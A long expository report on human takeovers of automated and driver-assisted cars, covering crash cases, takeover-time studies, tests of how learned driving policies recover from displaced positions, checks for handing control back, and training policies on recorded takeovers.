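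Waymo has changed its software many times since the crash and the Phoenix figures, so neither shows how its cars drive in 2026. But the company still makes counterfactual claims. On January 23, 2026, one of its driverless cars hit a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* quotes the company's claim that a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

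This simulation replaces the software with a human driver in "this same situation", presumably one also going 17 mph. A driver who had slowed further because children were arriving at school might have stopped in time, and a speeding driver would have hit the child harder.

### The boat ramp

*FSD Tries to Drive Straight Into Lake* (Landymore, 2026) describes a takeover in a video that Tesla owner Daniel Milligan posted in February 2026. He was using FSD (Supervised) at night on a quiet road when the car turned gently right onto a boat ramp and sped up toward a lake. He braked, which switched the software off, so this was a full takeover. His destination was a driveway about 50 feet away. When he repeated the trip in daylight, the car drove past the ramp, and he guessed that it could then detect the driveway or the water more clearly.

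Nobody has published a simulation of what would have happened if Milligan had not taken over. A still from the video shows the car going 7 mph, and at that speed it could stop in under a meter on dry, level pavement. The software might therefore have stopped the car at the water's edge, although a wet ramp would have made this harder. Milligan wrote that he would have liked to see what the software would have done.

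He was right to brake without waiting, because on an empty road braking would only have delayed him a few seconds if he had misjudged the danger, and otherwise it kept him out of the lake. The test driver in Mountain View faced a harder decision, because steering away from one vehicle meant moving into a lane that another might be using.

### A swerve onto the grass

Software can also avoid an obstacle while the driver is using one of the controls. *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Swerves To Avoid A Sideswipe In This Test* (Nedelea, 2025) describes tests that two YouTube channels staged on a closed track. The driver of a second car repeatedly tried to sideswipe a Model 3 running FSD (Supervised) version 14.1.7, and the Model 3 swerved away. When the other driver tried to force it off the road, it drove onto the grass rather than hit the other car. The driver of the Model 3 was pressing the accelerator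 to keep it moving.

The driver overrode only the speed. The software kept control of the steering and steered around the other car, even though it had not set the speed and this kind of driver behavior is rare in normal traffic.

But the pedal makes the result harder to interpret. Without it, the car might have slowed and let the other driver pass, which would usually be safer than driving on grass. In other tests that day, the software braked for an oncoming car and for a parked car that pulled out. The track had no other traffic, so a swerve could not put the Model 3 in front of a motorcyclist. Nedelea writes that the car avoided the sideswipe better than a human could, but the article doesn't describe a human driver taking the same test.

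### What happens after a driver takes over

Wang and Zhou's recordings of Level 2 driving, introduced earlier, are better evidence than these incidents of how well drivers usually take over, because most of the recordings show ordinary trips. Each clip covers ten seconds before and ten seconds after the assistance switched off. About two-thirds involve a carmaker's own system, and the rest involve openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners can add to many cars.

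Wang and Zhou report that the median minimum time to collision fell from 12.8 seconds in the five seconds before disengagement to 8.7 seconds in the five seconds after. Time to collision can keep falling even when a driver is braking hard enough to avoid a collision, so the drop does not necessarily mean that drivers made things worse.

Suppose a car is 40 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s, so the time to collision is 4 seconds. If the driver slows by 2 m/s² relative to the car ahead, the gap stops closing with 15 m to spare. Yet the time to collision keeps falling for the first 1.1 seconds, to about 3.9 seconds, because the gap at first shrinks proportionally faster than the closing speed. In the 2,031 recorded cases where the gap was closing at disengagement, Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the conflicts ended within about 2.1 seconds and three-quarters within five seconds. They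 counted a conflict as over when the gap stopped closing or the time to collision returned to its earlier level.

Drivers also tended to step in when the assistance was slow to brake. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to what people did after taking over, and used it to estimate how a person would have driven just before the takeover. The more urgently the assisted car was closing in compared with this estimate, the more likely a takeover became.

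The researchers separately examined 749 takeovers selected for small safety margins, unusual motion or a strong response. In 323 of these, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the vehicle was visible on video, but the logged data omitted it, showed it late or didn't match it. The driver may have noticed something the software missed in these cases, but the logs can't prove this because they don't always show what a carmaker's own system detected.

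### Quick reactions and good decisions

Takeover time depends heavily on what the driver was doing beforehand. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles published between 2010 and 2025, defines it as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one of those articles, a 2019 analysis of 520 cases by Zhang and colleagues, the overall average was 2.72 seconds, and study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 cases reported by four companies that were developing automated cars, the average was 1.14 seconds.

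At 60 mph, a car travels 31 m in 1.14 seconds and 73 m in 2.72 seconds. The shorter time probably reflects test drivers who were already watching the road, whereas many experiments give people a phone, a book or a video. Liang and colleagues found that takeover times usually have a long tail, so a warning long enough for the average driver can be much too short for the slowest drivers.

A takeover continues after the driver's first movement. Across ten studies that recommend how much warning to give, Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds, plus a further 6 seconds before the car reaches the limit of what it can handle. Drivers use that extra time to look around, choose a maneuver and carry it out. Liang and colleagues also note in their review that drivers with very little warning take over sooner but perform worse, partly because they overreact. The driver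 in Mountain View had no warning from the car and only a moment to choose.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, tested this kind of decision in a simulator built around a real car's cabin. Forty-one people aged 20 to 35 each took over 32 times, 1,312 takeovers in all. The simulated car approached a highway work zone in the left lane at 100 km/h. The driver had four to ten seconds' warning and had to brake and move right, into traffic that normally traveled at 80 km/h. Before most of the takeovers, the driver had been watching a video, playing a phone game or reading.

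Sun and colleagues studied 200 collisions, which they say were about 57.3% of the total. That implies about 349 collisions, or 27% of all takeovers. The rate on real roads could be very different, because the researchers designed the situation to be difficult and every driver had to change lanes. But the result shows that people often fail at this maneuver even with several seconds' warning.

One collision they describe in detail resembles the Mountain View crash. The driver took over about a second after the warning, 190 m before the work zone, and braked. About 100 m later, the driver began to move right, and a car coming from behind hit the driver's car. The driver's car had covered 145 m in the 9.4 seconds between takeover and impact, an average of about 55 km/h. Braking had made it much slower than the traffic it was joining, which made the lane change more dangerous.

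Sun and colleagues also built a model that estimates a driver's reaction delay and perception errors from the first movements after a takeover. It predicted 80.5% of the 200 collisions at least one second ahead, compared with 19.5% for a simple forecast that assumed every car would keep its speed and direction. A car could use such predictions to warn the driver or to intervene, but all 200 cases ended in collisions, so the test can't measure how often the model would raise a false alarm during a safe takeover.

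### Why incidents cannot give a rate

To find out how often takeovers help, we need to know both what happened and what the software would have done. That gives four combinations, and the Waymo data contains examples of each.

| If the software had kept driving | The takeover ended in a collision | The takeover ended safely |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Two Phoenix cases, both milder than in simulation | 27 Phoenix cases |
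| No collision | Mountain View, according to Waymo | Nearly all Phoenix takeovers |

Crash reports, including those on Tesla's remote takeovers, cover only events that involved a collision. They leave out takeovers that prevented one, so a collection of these reports would make takeovers look useless. In the reports that *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) examined, a collision immediately followed 68% of takeovers. Viral videos have the opposite bias and would make takeovers look essential. Milligan's post had over 1.2 million views, according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ tried to drive owner into a lake* (2026), but few people would share a video of a driver braking for no good reason.

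Adding more incidents of the same kind doesn't solve this, because the same cases would still be missing. Calculating a rate requires a record of every takeover over a known distance and an estimate of what would have happened without each one. Waymo's Phoenix data comes closest, with one predicted contact avoided per 226,000 miles. That figure depends on Waymo's own simulations and applies to trained operators whom the company monitored for drowsiness. Schwall and colleagues warn against using the operators' performance to predict how ordinary drivers would do. They also don't count takeovers that turned a safe situation into a collision, so the net benefit is unknown.

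Wang and Zhou's dataset covers many more kinds of cars and drivers, but it can't show what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on. It contains clips around takeovers rather than continuous driving, so it can't be used to calculate takeovers per mile.

### When taking over helps

A takeover is most likely to help when the driver has noticed something the software has missed and can respond by slowing down. Milligan's case meets both conditions. The driver needs to be watching the road already, because someone who looks up from a phone spends the first seconds working out what is happening.

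As with automatic evasion, braking within the lane is usually safer than swerving, which can surprise someone who has just entered the next lane. Steering is the right choice when the car can't stop in time and the driver knows the next lane is clear.

In Mountain View, the driver had noticed the car on the left, and the software was also tracking the motorcycle on the right. The takeover ended the software's control of the minivan, but the sensors could still have helped. After a takeover, a car can keep monitoring the next lane and sound an alarm, or make the wheel harder to turn, when the driver steers toward someone. Tesla's Automatic Collision Evasion goes further and takes control itself. A warning would leave the decision to the driver, but it would have to come almost immediately to prevent a crash like this one.

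## Tests of whether a learned policy recovers from an unusual position

When a driver lets go of the wheel with two tires on the sidewalk, the software has to drive from there. Researchers can test how well a policy does this by starting it in an awkward position in a simulator. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) started two policies near the edge of a road, where the car had to turn slowly and carefully to stay on it. The policy trained by imitation steered too little and drifted off the road. The other policy, which had the same basic design but had learned by self-play, slowed down and steered back into its lane.

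This is a single example, and Rowe and colleagues don't report how often each policy succeeded from such starts. But they also ran larger tests, one of which placed cars in displaced positions.

### How self-play works

In self-play, copies of one policy drive all the cars in a simulation, and the policy learns from what happens to each car. The copies drive badly at first, so they often end up close to the road edge or in each other's way. This gives the policy practice in positions that recordings of competent drivers rarely contain.

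Rowe and colleagues first trained a small "teacher" network that received the exact positions of lanes, traffic lights and other cars. It learned by reinforcement learning over 25 billion steps, with points for progress and penalties for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. They then trained a larger "student" network that received only simple computer-drawn images. The student drove the cars, and the researchers ran the teacher for four seconds from the positions the student reached, then trained the student to match the teacher's path. This is again the DAgger method, with a network as the expert. Finally, they adapted the student's vision to real camera images without changing the part that plans the path.

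One comparison of self-play with imitation of human driving used NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark built from real driving scenes. It scores the path a policy plans for the next few seconds, both from the car's recorded position and from positions displaced from it, and higher scores are better.

| Policy | Training | Score from recorded positions | Score from displaced positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one path | Imitation | 65.2 | 38.4 |
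| Plans one path | Self-play | 60.9 | 45.5 |
| Chooses among 64 paths | Imitation | 80.9 | 59.4 |
| Chooses among 64 paths | Self-play | 77.8 | 63.5 |

Self-play improved results from displaced positions but made them slightly worse from ordinary ones. For the policy that plans one path, the score for staying on the drivable area from displaced starts rose from 68.5 to 77.4, but many plans still ran off the road.

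Imitation can also improve recovery if the training data includes examples of it. When the 64-path policy learned from human driving plus simulated recoveries, it scored 84.2 from recorded positions and 64.6 from displaced ones, slightly better than self-play on both. Rowe and colleagues point out that the people who made the simulated recoveries chose paths that score well on this benchmark.

In another benchmark, HUGSIM, the policy drives continuously through 345 reconstructed real scenes. Self-play raised the single-path policy's score from 20.7 to 33.2. Rowe and colleagues also trained students in simpler ways in their own simulator. One that only copied recorded driving scored 18.6, and one that learned from states it had reached itself, but drove just one car, scored 30.1. Most of the gain therefore came from practicing in states the policy itself had reached, and a smaller part from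 filling the road with its copies.

The imitation-trained 64-path policy did better than the self-play version in HUGSIM's hardest scenes, where other cars try to cause a crash, scoring 32.5 to 21.6. Rowe and colleagues attribute this to the imitation policy's habit of driving fast, which let it get away from the aggressive cars. Across all scenes, the imitation policy crashed at an average of about 12 mph, compared with about 4 mph for the self-play version.

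### Self-play practice ended at the road edge

These results don't show whether the self-play policy could return from a sidewalk. In Rowe and colleagues' simulator, a car that leaves the road stops and becomes an obstacle for other cars. When they collected paths for the student to copy, they also discarded any path that left the road, along with all later paths by the same car in that episode. The student therefore learned to turn back before crossing the edge, but it had no examples of returning to the road after crossing it.

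This is a reasonable way to train a car to stay on the road, because copying a bad path would do harm. But training also needs to reward the policy for returning to the road after leaving it. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a version trained only on a score for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, with no reward for progress, slowed down in an intersection and was hit from behind. If a car trained that way ended up on a grass verge, the policy might keep it there to avoid further penalties.

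Training also included few high speeds because the simulator's basic vehicle model caps speed at slightly above the fastest speed in each scene's human recording. A car doing 70 mph on a 30 mph street would hardly ever appear, so the results are better evidence about recovery from sideways displacement than about recovery from an accelerator override.

### Earlier training with artificial displacements

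Developers have taught policies to recover from small displacements for at least a decade. According to Kieto, NVIDIA's PilotNet (2016) learned from camera images that engineers had shifted and rotated. The DART method (2017) instead added noise to the expert's driving so that the recordings included the expert's corrections.

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, trained a policy on 300 hours of human driving and then used it to drive a real car in downtown San Francisco. During training, they artificially displaced the car in some examples but kept the human's path as the target, so the network had to plan a way back to it. They also penalized tight curves and abrupt changes in acceleration to make the return smooth.

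A set of rules checked each planned path for collisions, traffic violations and maneuvers the car could not physically perform before the car followed it. If the path failed, the system chose the most similar acceptable path from a set of alternatives aligned with the lane. In simulation, this reduced collisions from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles, although the car fell behind the human driver's progress more often.

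One of those rules rejects any path that leaves the drivable surface. A car that starts on the sidewalk could therefore get stuck there, like the robotaxi on the grass, even if the learned policy planned a good way back.

### A proposed test with a clear pass mark

Kieto reports, as a qualitative observation, that the policy occasionally recovers from large deviations. It proposes a test to measure these recoveries, but nobody had run it when the study came out in September 2026.

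The test would start the car 1, 2 or 3 m to either side of the lane's center line, pointing straight ahead or turned by 15° or 30° in either direction. That makes 30 starting poses at each location. The policy would pass if, within five seconds and without a collision, it brought the car to less than 0.5 m from the center line and less than 5° from the lane's direction, and kept it there for one second. Plotting the pass rate for each starting pose would show the offsets and angles at which recovery begins to fail.

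These distances fit the blocked-lane case well, since a car with two tires on the sidewalk is roughly 1 to 2.5 m from the center line of a 3.5 m lane that runs along the curb. The test would go well beyond the training distribution, because the largest starting displacements are 12 times the sideways variation and 10 times the variation in angle that Kieto's policy was trained on.

However, the proposal doesn't set a starting speed, which matters a lot after an override. Suppose the car points 30° away from the road and turns back as hard as its tires allow, with the 0.8 g of grip assumed for Katy. At 18 mph, the target speed in Kieto's recordings, it moves about 1.1 m farther sideways before it is parallel to the road again. At 60 mph, it moves about 12 m, far enough to reach a front yard. Testing recovery after an override would therefore require several starting speeds, including some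 well above the speed limit.

Kieto's policy also received a series of points along the lane, calculated from the simulator's map and the car's exact position. These points, which a real car may lack, gave the policy the lane's location even when the camera didn't show it. There were also no vehicles or pedestrians in the car's way.

### Starting outside the mapped road

A policy can be very good at staying on the road and still fail when it starts elsewhere. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) adapted a policy trained on human driving in Boston to Singapore by self-play on a map of the city. The share of simulated trips that reached their destination rose from 42% to more than 90%, and the share that failed by leaving the road fell from 36% to 0.9%.

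In some test scenes, cars happened to start in parking lots or access areas missing from the map, and the adapted policy behaved erratically. In the example Wang and colleagues describe, the car first headed for the road. But its destination was also off the mapped road, so it eventually turned left and drove off the road again.

Wang and colleagues blame the missing lanes and road boundaries, which the policy uses to work out where it may drive. The off-road destination also complicates the case, because it gave the car a reason to leave the road. Wang and colleagues stress that such failures were uncommon, but few trips began off-road, so this doesn't show that the policy usually coped with those starts.

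The same combination could easily arise after an override. A driver might steer around a barrier in a parking lot and hand back control while the navigation is set to a building entrance on the other side. If the map shows neither the lot's lanes nor its exits, the software has to determine where it may drive from its cameras alone. A carmaker could at least have the software check that the car is on a mapped road before accepting a handback, and ask the driver to keep driving if it is not.

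### Returning control to a policy that repeats its mistake

Moving a stuck car may not help if the policy then drives as it did before. Fatima, Ellefsen and Moonen (2026), in *CRRL*, tested this in the CARLA simulator. They added a rule-based recovery module to a policy trained by reinforcement learning without one. The module took over after a collision, when the car left the road, or when it had barely moved for 50 steps. It then tried a series of simple movements, such as reversing with the wheel turned.

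On a straight road, the policy drove an average of 36 m per run by itself but only 22 m with the module, over 20 runs each. Fatima and colleagues explain that the policy had never encountered such interventions in training. After the module moved the car, the policy repeated the actions that had gotten it stuck, and the module had to intervene again.

Fatima and colleagues then trained the policy further with a recovery module active, and gave it extra reward for actions with a low estimated risk of collision. The average distance rose to 39 m. But collisions on the straight road also rose, from 0.85 per run for the original policy without the module to about 4. They attribute this increase mainly to the recovery movements, and consider the collision rate too high for use on real roads.

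A similar loop could follow a human override, although this study tested only interventions by software. Suppose an assisted car has stopped behind a parked van. The driver steers partly around the van and lets go, and the software steers back into the lane behind it. The driver may have to override the software repeatedly until the car has passed the van.

The rule for returning control probably contributed to the problem. The module gave control back once the car exceeded 5 km/h or after 30 steps, whichever came first. Neither condition checks whether the policy can drive safely from the car's new position.

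### Estimating whether a policy can recover

*Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) describes a way to make that check while the car is moving. The method leaves the original policy unchanged and adds a corrective branch, a network that adjusts the policy's planned path. Two other networks estimate when the adjustments are necessary and whether they can work.

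The estimate F indicates whether the original policy will stay safe if it continues from the car's current state. To train it, Guan and Li ran the policy in simulation. If the car finished a run without colliding or leaving the drivable area, they labeled every moment in the run 1. If the run failed, they labeled every moment up to the failure 0. The network learned to predict these labels.

The estimate G indicates whether the corrective branch can bring the car back to a state that the original policy can handle, and how quickly. In theory, G is 1 if the car is already in such a state, and 0 if it has crashed, has left the drivable area or can no longer recover. If recovery takes n steps, G is a fixed number below 1, raised to the power n. Guan and Li used 0.99 for this number in training, so a recovery in 50 steps gives a G of about 0.61, and a G of 0.1 corresponds to about 229 steps.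 In practice, a low G may also mean that a quick recovery is possible but unlikely.

The branch starts adjusting the path when F is below 0.3 and G is at least 0.1. It continues until F rises above 0.9, and then the original policy resumes. The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 keeps the car from switching rapidly back and forth. If F is below 0.3 but G is below 0.1, the branch does not start, and the original policy keeps driving even though it will probably fail.

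A simple simulation illustrates why G depends on the policy as well as the place. Guan and Li simulated a highway with an on-ramp and a construction zone, using a policy that steered toward the center line when the car was close to it and away from it when the car was farther out. The corrective branch learned to bring the car back from a wider area around the center line. But from some positions on the on-ramp, the car could not return to the states this policy could handle, even though a suitable policy could have kept it safe. Similarly, an override can leave a car in no immediate danger but in a position where its software should not take over.

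### The red-light example

Guan and Li tested the method on a scene recorded in real traffic that they had not used to train the corrective branch. The car approaches a red light at about 17 mph. A vehicle moving toward the main road from the side stops to let the car pass. The original policy keeps slowing for the light, and F falls below 0.3 at 9.0 seconds. At 11.3 seconds the other vehicle starts moving again. The original policy brakes harder, but the two vehicles collide at 14.1 seconds.

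With the corrective branch, the car takes a different course.

| Time | Who controls the path | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Until 9.0 s | Original policy | The car slows for the red light |
| 9.0–9.9 s | Policy with corrections | The car speeds up |
| 9.9–11.4 s | Original policy | The other vehicle starts moving at 11.3 s |
| 11.4–12.3 s | Policy with corrections | The car speeds up again |
| 12.3–12.9 s | Original policy | The other vehicle accelerates harder at the end |
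| 12.9–13.2 s | Policy with corrections | A brief final correction |
| After 13.2 s | Original policy | The car gets past |

The branch was active for only 2.1 seconds in total. It shifted the path to the left, and the car passed the other vehicle with 53 cm of clearance. When Guan and Li removed either of the first two corrections, the car crashed. When they removed the last one, the car still got past, but with 45 cm of clearance.

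The branch avoided the crash by speeding up toward a red light, which makes the example less reassuring. Guan and Li don't state whether the light was still red when the car passed through, but their training labels count only collisions and leaving the drivable area as failures. Those labels don't directly train the branch to obey traffic lights. The other vehicle also followed its recorded path in both versions, whereas a real driver might have braked on seeing the car accelerate, or might have expected it to stop.

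The original policy crashed or left the drivable area in 244 of 1,708 scenes. The corrective branch prevented this in 117 of the 244 (48%) but introduced failures in 13 of the 1,464 scenes that had been safe. Overall, the number of unsafe scenes fell by 43%, from 244 to 140.

Guan and Li also retrained the entire policy by reinforcement learning on the same unsafe scenes. This repaired 45.5% of the failures but caused 593 new ones in scenes that had been safe. Restricting changes to states where the original policy was likely to fail therefore did much less harm.

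The proof shows that the method keeps the car safe as long as every disturbance leaves it in a recoverable state. It assumes that F and G are exact and that each action has a predictable result. The networks only approximate F and G, and the 13 new failures show that the approximation matters. In about 17% of the originally unsafe scenes, the branch never intervened because either F stayed too high or G was too low.

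### Checks before handback

Guan and Li consider disturbances such as a vehicle running a red light and errors in carrying out the policy's commands. Much like these, a human override can leave the policy in a state that its own commands did not produce. Guan and Li did not test overrides, though, so it is an inference that their estimates could be used to control handback.

The software could keep calculating both estimates while the driver is in control. When the driver lets go, it could follow rules like these.

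| Estimates when the driver lets go | Possible response |
|---|---|
| F above 0.9 | The original policy takes over |
| F of 0.9 or less, G at least 0.1 | The policy drives with corrections until F exceeds 0.9 |
| F of 0.9 or less, G below 0.1 | The car asks the driver to keep driving, and stops if nobody responds |

This is more cautious than the published method, which starts the branch only when F is below 0.3. A policy that is already driving can reasonably continue at an F of 0.6, but software that has not yet taken over can wait for a better value.

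A learned estimate could catch problems that a simple position check would miss. GM's centering rule for Super Cruise works well for a small detour around a pothole, and Kieto's limits of 0.5 m and 5° could serve as a similar check. But a perfectly centered car doing 60 mph on a residential street could pass both checks seconds before reaching a corner it is going too fast to take. F could fall in that case if its training included such speeds.

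The method needs a different definition of failure to handle a car on the sidewalk. Guan and Li count leaving the drivable area as a failure, so F and G should both be 0 for such a car. The car would then refuse the handback, and the driver would have to steer back to the road. That is safe, but it gives the software no way to recover by itself. The networks might not produce those zeros, because their training runs covered the approach to a failure rather than what follows it. To handle the blocked-lane case, engineers would have to treat a slow return from the sidewalk as recoverable and train on many examples of it.

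The threshold would also need adjusting. If F were an accurate probability, a value of 0.9 would mean the policy fails in one in ten such cases, which is far too often for something drivers do every day. A carmaker could calibrate F using its own logs, by calculating F for past handbacks and counting how often the driver had to step in again within ten seconds.

Refusing too many handbacks also causes problems. Guan and Li's branch intervened in 5.8% of the scenes in which the original policy was safe on its own. A driver who taps the accelerator at every stop sign hands control of the speed back to the software several times per trip, and would soon tire of needless warnings. The driver may also misunderstand which controls the software is operating after each refusal, so the car would have to signal clearly that it has not taken over.

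### What simulation leaves out

The road surface in these tests is much simpler than a real one. Rowe and colleagues' simulator draws roads as flat strips, and Wang and colleagues' simulator changes each car's position and direction directly, without modeling the tires. A real curb can jolt the car sideways. If two wheels are on wet grass and two on asphalt, braking pulls the car toward the asphalt, because those tires grip better. A policy trained without these effects may steer the wrong amount just as the car is rejoining the road.

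Camera images from unusual positions are another gap. Rowe and colleagues adapted their student's vision using real images from ordinary driving, so its real training images included few such views. NAVSIM-v2 tests displaced positions with synthetic views, which may not reproduce how a street looks from behind a row of parked cars or through tall grass.

Pedestrians are the main concern when a car is on a sidewalk, but in Rowe and colleagues' training simulations, pedestrians and cyclists follow recorded paths whatever the cars do. A real person who sees a car coming along the sidewalk may stop, jump back or run into the road. A policy trained with simulated pedestrians who always keep walking can learn to expect people to continue in a straight line.

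The tests also gave the policies sole control of the car, whereas a driver who has just overridden the steering may let go gradually. If the software steers right to rejoin the lane while the driver is still holding the wheel straight, the torque sensor may register the driver's grip as a new override, and the system could switch off before the car is back in the lane. Researchers could study this in a driving simulator by measuring how hard people hold a motorized steering wheel while the policy recovers.

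Pressing the accelerator causes a different error in G, which is calculated as if the software could choose any action, including braking. During a partial override, the software may control only the steering, so G would have to be calculated using only the actions still available to the software. In Katy, there were roughly three seconds when braking could still have prevented the crash but steering could not. An estimate that included braking would have rated the car as recoverable during that time, even though the software might have been unable to slow it down.

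## Training a driving policy on human takeovers

When a driver takes over, the car records a person driving in a state the software reached by itself, or going somewhere the software would not have gone. If developers add these recordings to the training data, the policy has at least one example of what to do in states that used to be out of distribution. How good that example is depends on why the driver took over, which the log usually doesn't include.

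### From DAgger to human takeovers

The method goes back to DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross and colleagues designed to train a policy on the states it reaches by itself. It works like this:

1. Train a policy to imitate recordings of an expert.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
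5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game, on a floating track with no barriers. A policy trained only on the expert's laps kept falling off no matter how many laps they added, because the laps were nearly all alike. DAgger used one lap of about 1,000 images per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off. In their tests with Super Mario Bros., plain imitation often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the recordings contained no examples of getting away from one at close range.

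Step 3 is awkward when the expert is a person in a moving car. In the simplest version of DAgger, the policy drives while the person turns a wheel that controls nothing. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that people need to feel the car respond to steer well. In another version, control switches at random between the person and the policy, which can feel like a delay in the steering and cause people to overcorrect. Both versions also let a half-trained policy drive into danger.

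HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) lets the person take full control when the state looks unsafe, drive back to a safe one, and then return control. Only the recovery goes into the training data. In the test car, the driver took full control by turning the wheel and returned it by pressing a button.

The test car had to weave between simulated parked cars on a simulated two-lane road. Over roughly a kilometer of driving each, the behavior cloning policy left the road six times, the DAgger policy once and the HG-DAgger policy never. A difference of one departure is too small to rank DAgger and HG-DAgger, but HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily in simulation.

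Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to estimate risk. Their policy was a group of neural networks, and they measured its "doubt" by how much the networks disagreed. They set a threshold at the average doubt in the most recent quarter of the driver's takeovers. In simulation, the policy crashed about 12 times as often per meter when its starting doubt was above this threshold as when it was below. A carmaker could use a similar check before handback.

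### Moving a late correction earlier

HG-DAgger records nothing from before the takeover, when the mistake usually begins. In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed why this period matters by retraining a policy in simulated scenes based on real robotaxi disengagements in China. The policy hardly improved when the training scenes began at the moment of disengagement. When they began as another road user first did something unfamiliar, it passed 82% of scenes with someone rushing across the road and 81% of scenes with a car cutting in, compared with 55% and 58% after training on plain replays of the logs.

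Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, address the same problem without building new practice scenes. They used 11,162 takeovers, about four million frames of data, from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Their driving model plans the next six seconds at every step. If the driver takes over two seconds into that window, the recorded path contains two seconds of the software's mistake followed by four seconds of the driver's correction, so a policy that copies the path learns to make the mistake before correcting it.

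Suppose the car is going 10 m/s toward a street cleaner, and the driver takes over after two seconds and steers left. The recorded path runs straight for 20 m before it bends. To move the correction 1.5 seconds earlier, Ren and colleagues cut the first 1.5 seconds, move the rest back so that it starts at the car's current position, and fill the end with later parts of the recording. The path now bends after 5 m. They make five versions, shifted by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, and reject any whose initial speed or direction differs too much from the car's.

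Some shifted paths are still wrong because the road doesn't shift with them. In two of the four scenes that Ren and colleagues illustrate, a right turn at night and a sharply curved ramp, some shifted paths leave the drivable area. The researchers therefore add the model's own 32 plans and three random variations of each. Together with the recorded path and the five shifted ones, there are 134 candidates.

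A separate network then scores the candidates. From ordinary driving and driving after a takeover, it learns to favor the candidate closest to the recorded path. For the six seconds before a takeover, this objective has only a tenth of the weight, and the network also learns to score the recorded path below the alternatives. It can't learn from these scenes which alternative is right, because nobody drove the alternatives.

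The highest-scoring candidate replaces the recorded path as the training target only in those six seconds, and only if its score is more than 0.1 higher. This changed about a third of the targets in this window. Ren and colleagues then retrained the part of the model that plans and selects paths.

The test used scenes from other takeover logs, rebuilt in a simulator. The car passed a scene if it produced valid paths and didn't hit a road user, an obstacle or a curb. The table gives the share of the 587 scenes that the car passed, with separate columns for scenes in which another vehicle cuts in and scenes in which the car must get around an obstacle despite oncoming traffic.

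| Training | All scenes | Cut-in | Obstacle with oncoming traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (deployed model) | 70.9% | 86.9% | 40.8% |
| Recorded paths adjusted by optimization | 71.9% | 81.6% | 40.8% |
| Best-scoring of the model's own plans | 73.4% | 84.9% | 49.0% |
| Paths chosen by fixed rules | 75.1% | 86.1% | 49.0% |
| Direct imitation of the recorded paths | 75.3% | 84.9% | 38.8% |
| Scorer used directly as a reward | 77.3% | 88.2% | 36.7% |
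| Full method | 81.6% | 92.7% | 51.0% |

Direct imitation reduced failed scenes from 171 to 145, and the full method reduced them to 108, so even imperfect takeovers are worth learning from. But direct imitation did slightly worse than the deployed model in both of the separate categories, as you would expect if drivers often corrected too late. In the last column, which is the closest to the blocked-lane case, the full method still failed in almost half of the scenes.

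The longest shifts seem to matter most. With shifts of up to 1.5 seconds, the policy passed 75.9% of scenes, and adding the 2.0- and 2.5-second shifts raised this to 81.5%. Since drivers often need more than a second to take over, a useful correction may have to start well before the recorded one. The gain is large for two extra shifts, though, so part of it could be due to chance differences between training runs.

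All the test scenes came from takeover logs, so the results don't show whether the new policy drives worse in ordinary traffic. Guan and Li found that this can happen when they retrained an entire policy on its failures. The other vehicles in the simulator followed their recorded paths, so they could not react to the car.

### What to do with a sidewalk detour

In the earlier example, a driver steers around a delivery van by putting two of the car's tires on the sidewalk. The log shows the car waiting behind the van, the takeover, the climb over the curb, the pass and the return to the lane.

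A driver might take over and steer onto the sidewalk to get around a stopped van. If the carmaker trains the policy to imitate the whole recording, the policy learns that cars may drive on sidewalks. The driver may have checked that nobody was coming and seen that the van would be there for a while. The policy receives the images and the path, but one example doesn't show which details made the detour acceptable. It might associate the detour with the van, with any stopped vehicle or with a low curb.

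Developers also tend to give rare data extra weight. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew a fifth of their training samples from takeovers to keep about three million frames of ordinary driving from outweighing them. With that weighting, a few detours could influence the policy far out of proportion to their number.

The method from Ren and colleagues would not solve this. It changes targets only before a takeover, so the driver's path remains the target for the driving on the sidewalk that follows. The method could also shift the curb climb earlier. At 10 mph, a two-second shift would put the climb about 9 m earlier on the route, where there may be a tree.

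If the carmaker discards the recording of a takeover, the policy won't learn bad driving from it, but it also won't have an example to follow when a driver lets go of the wheel with two tires on the sidewalk.

A filter could keep only the driver's return to the lane after passing the van, which is worth copying whatever the reason for the detour. Every example would begin with the car already on the sidewalk, so none would show it leaving the lane. HG-DAgger similarly records only the recovery, but here the human caused the unusual state.

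Zhou and colleagues use a different filter that removes whole takeovers that don't reflect a policy failure. A network predicts where nearby road users will go, based on situations from the policy's training. If none of them does anything very unlikely under those predictions before the disengagement, the filter classifies the takeover as casual and removes it. The filter correctly classified 92.5% of 2,400 frames as casual, but these frames came from normal driving and were only a stand-in for casual takeovers.

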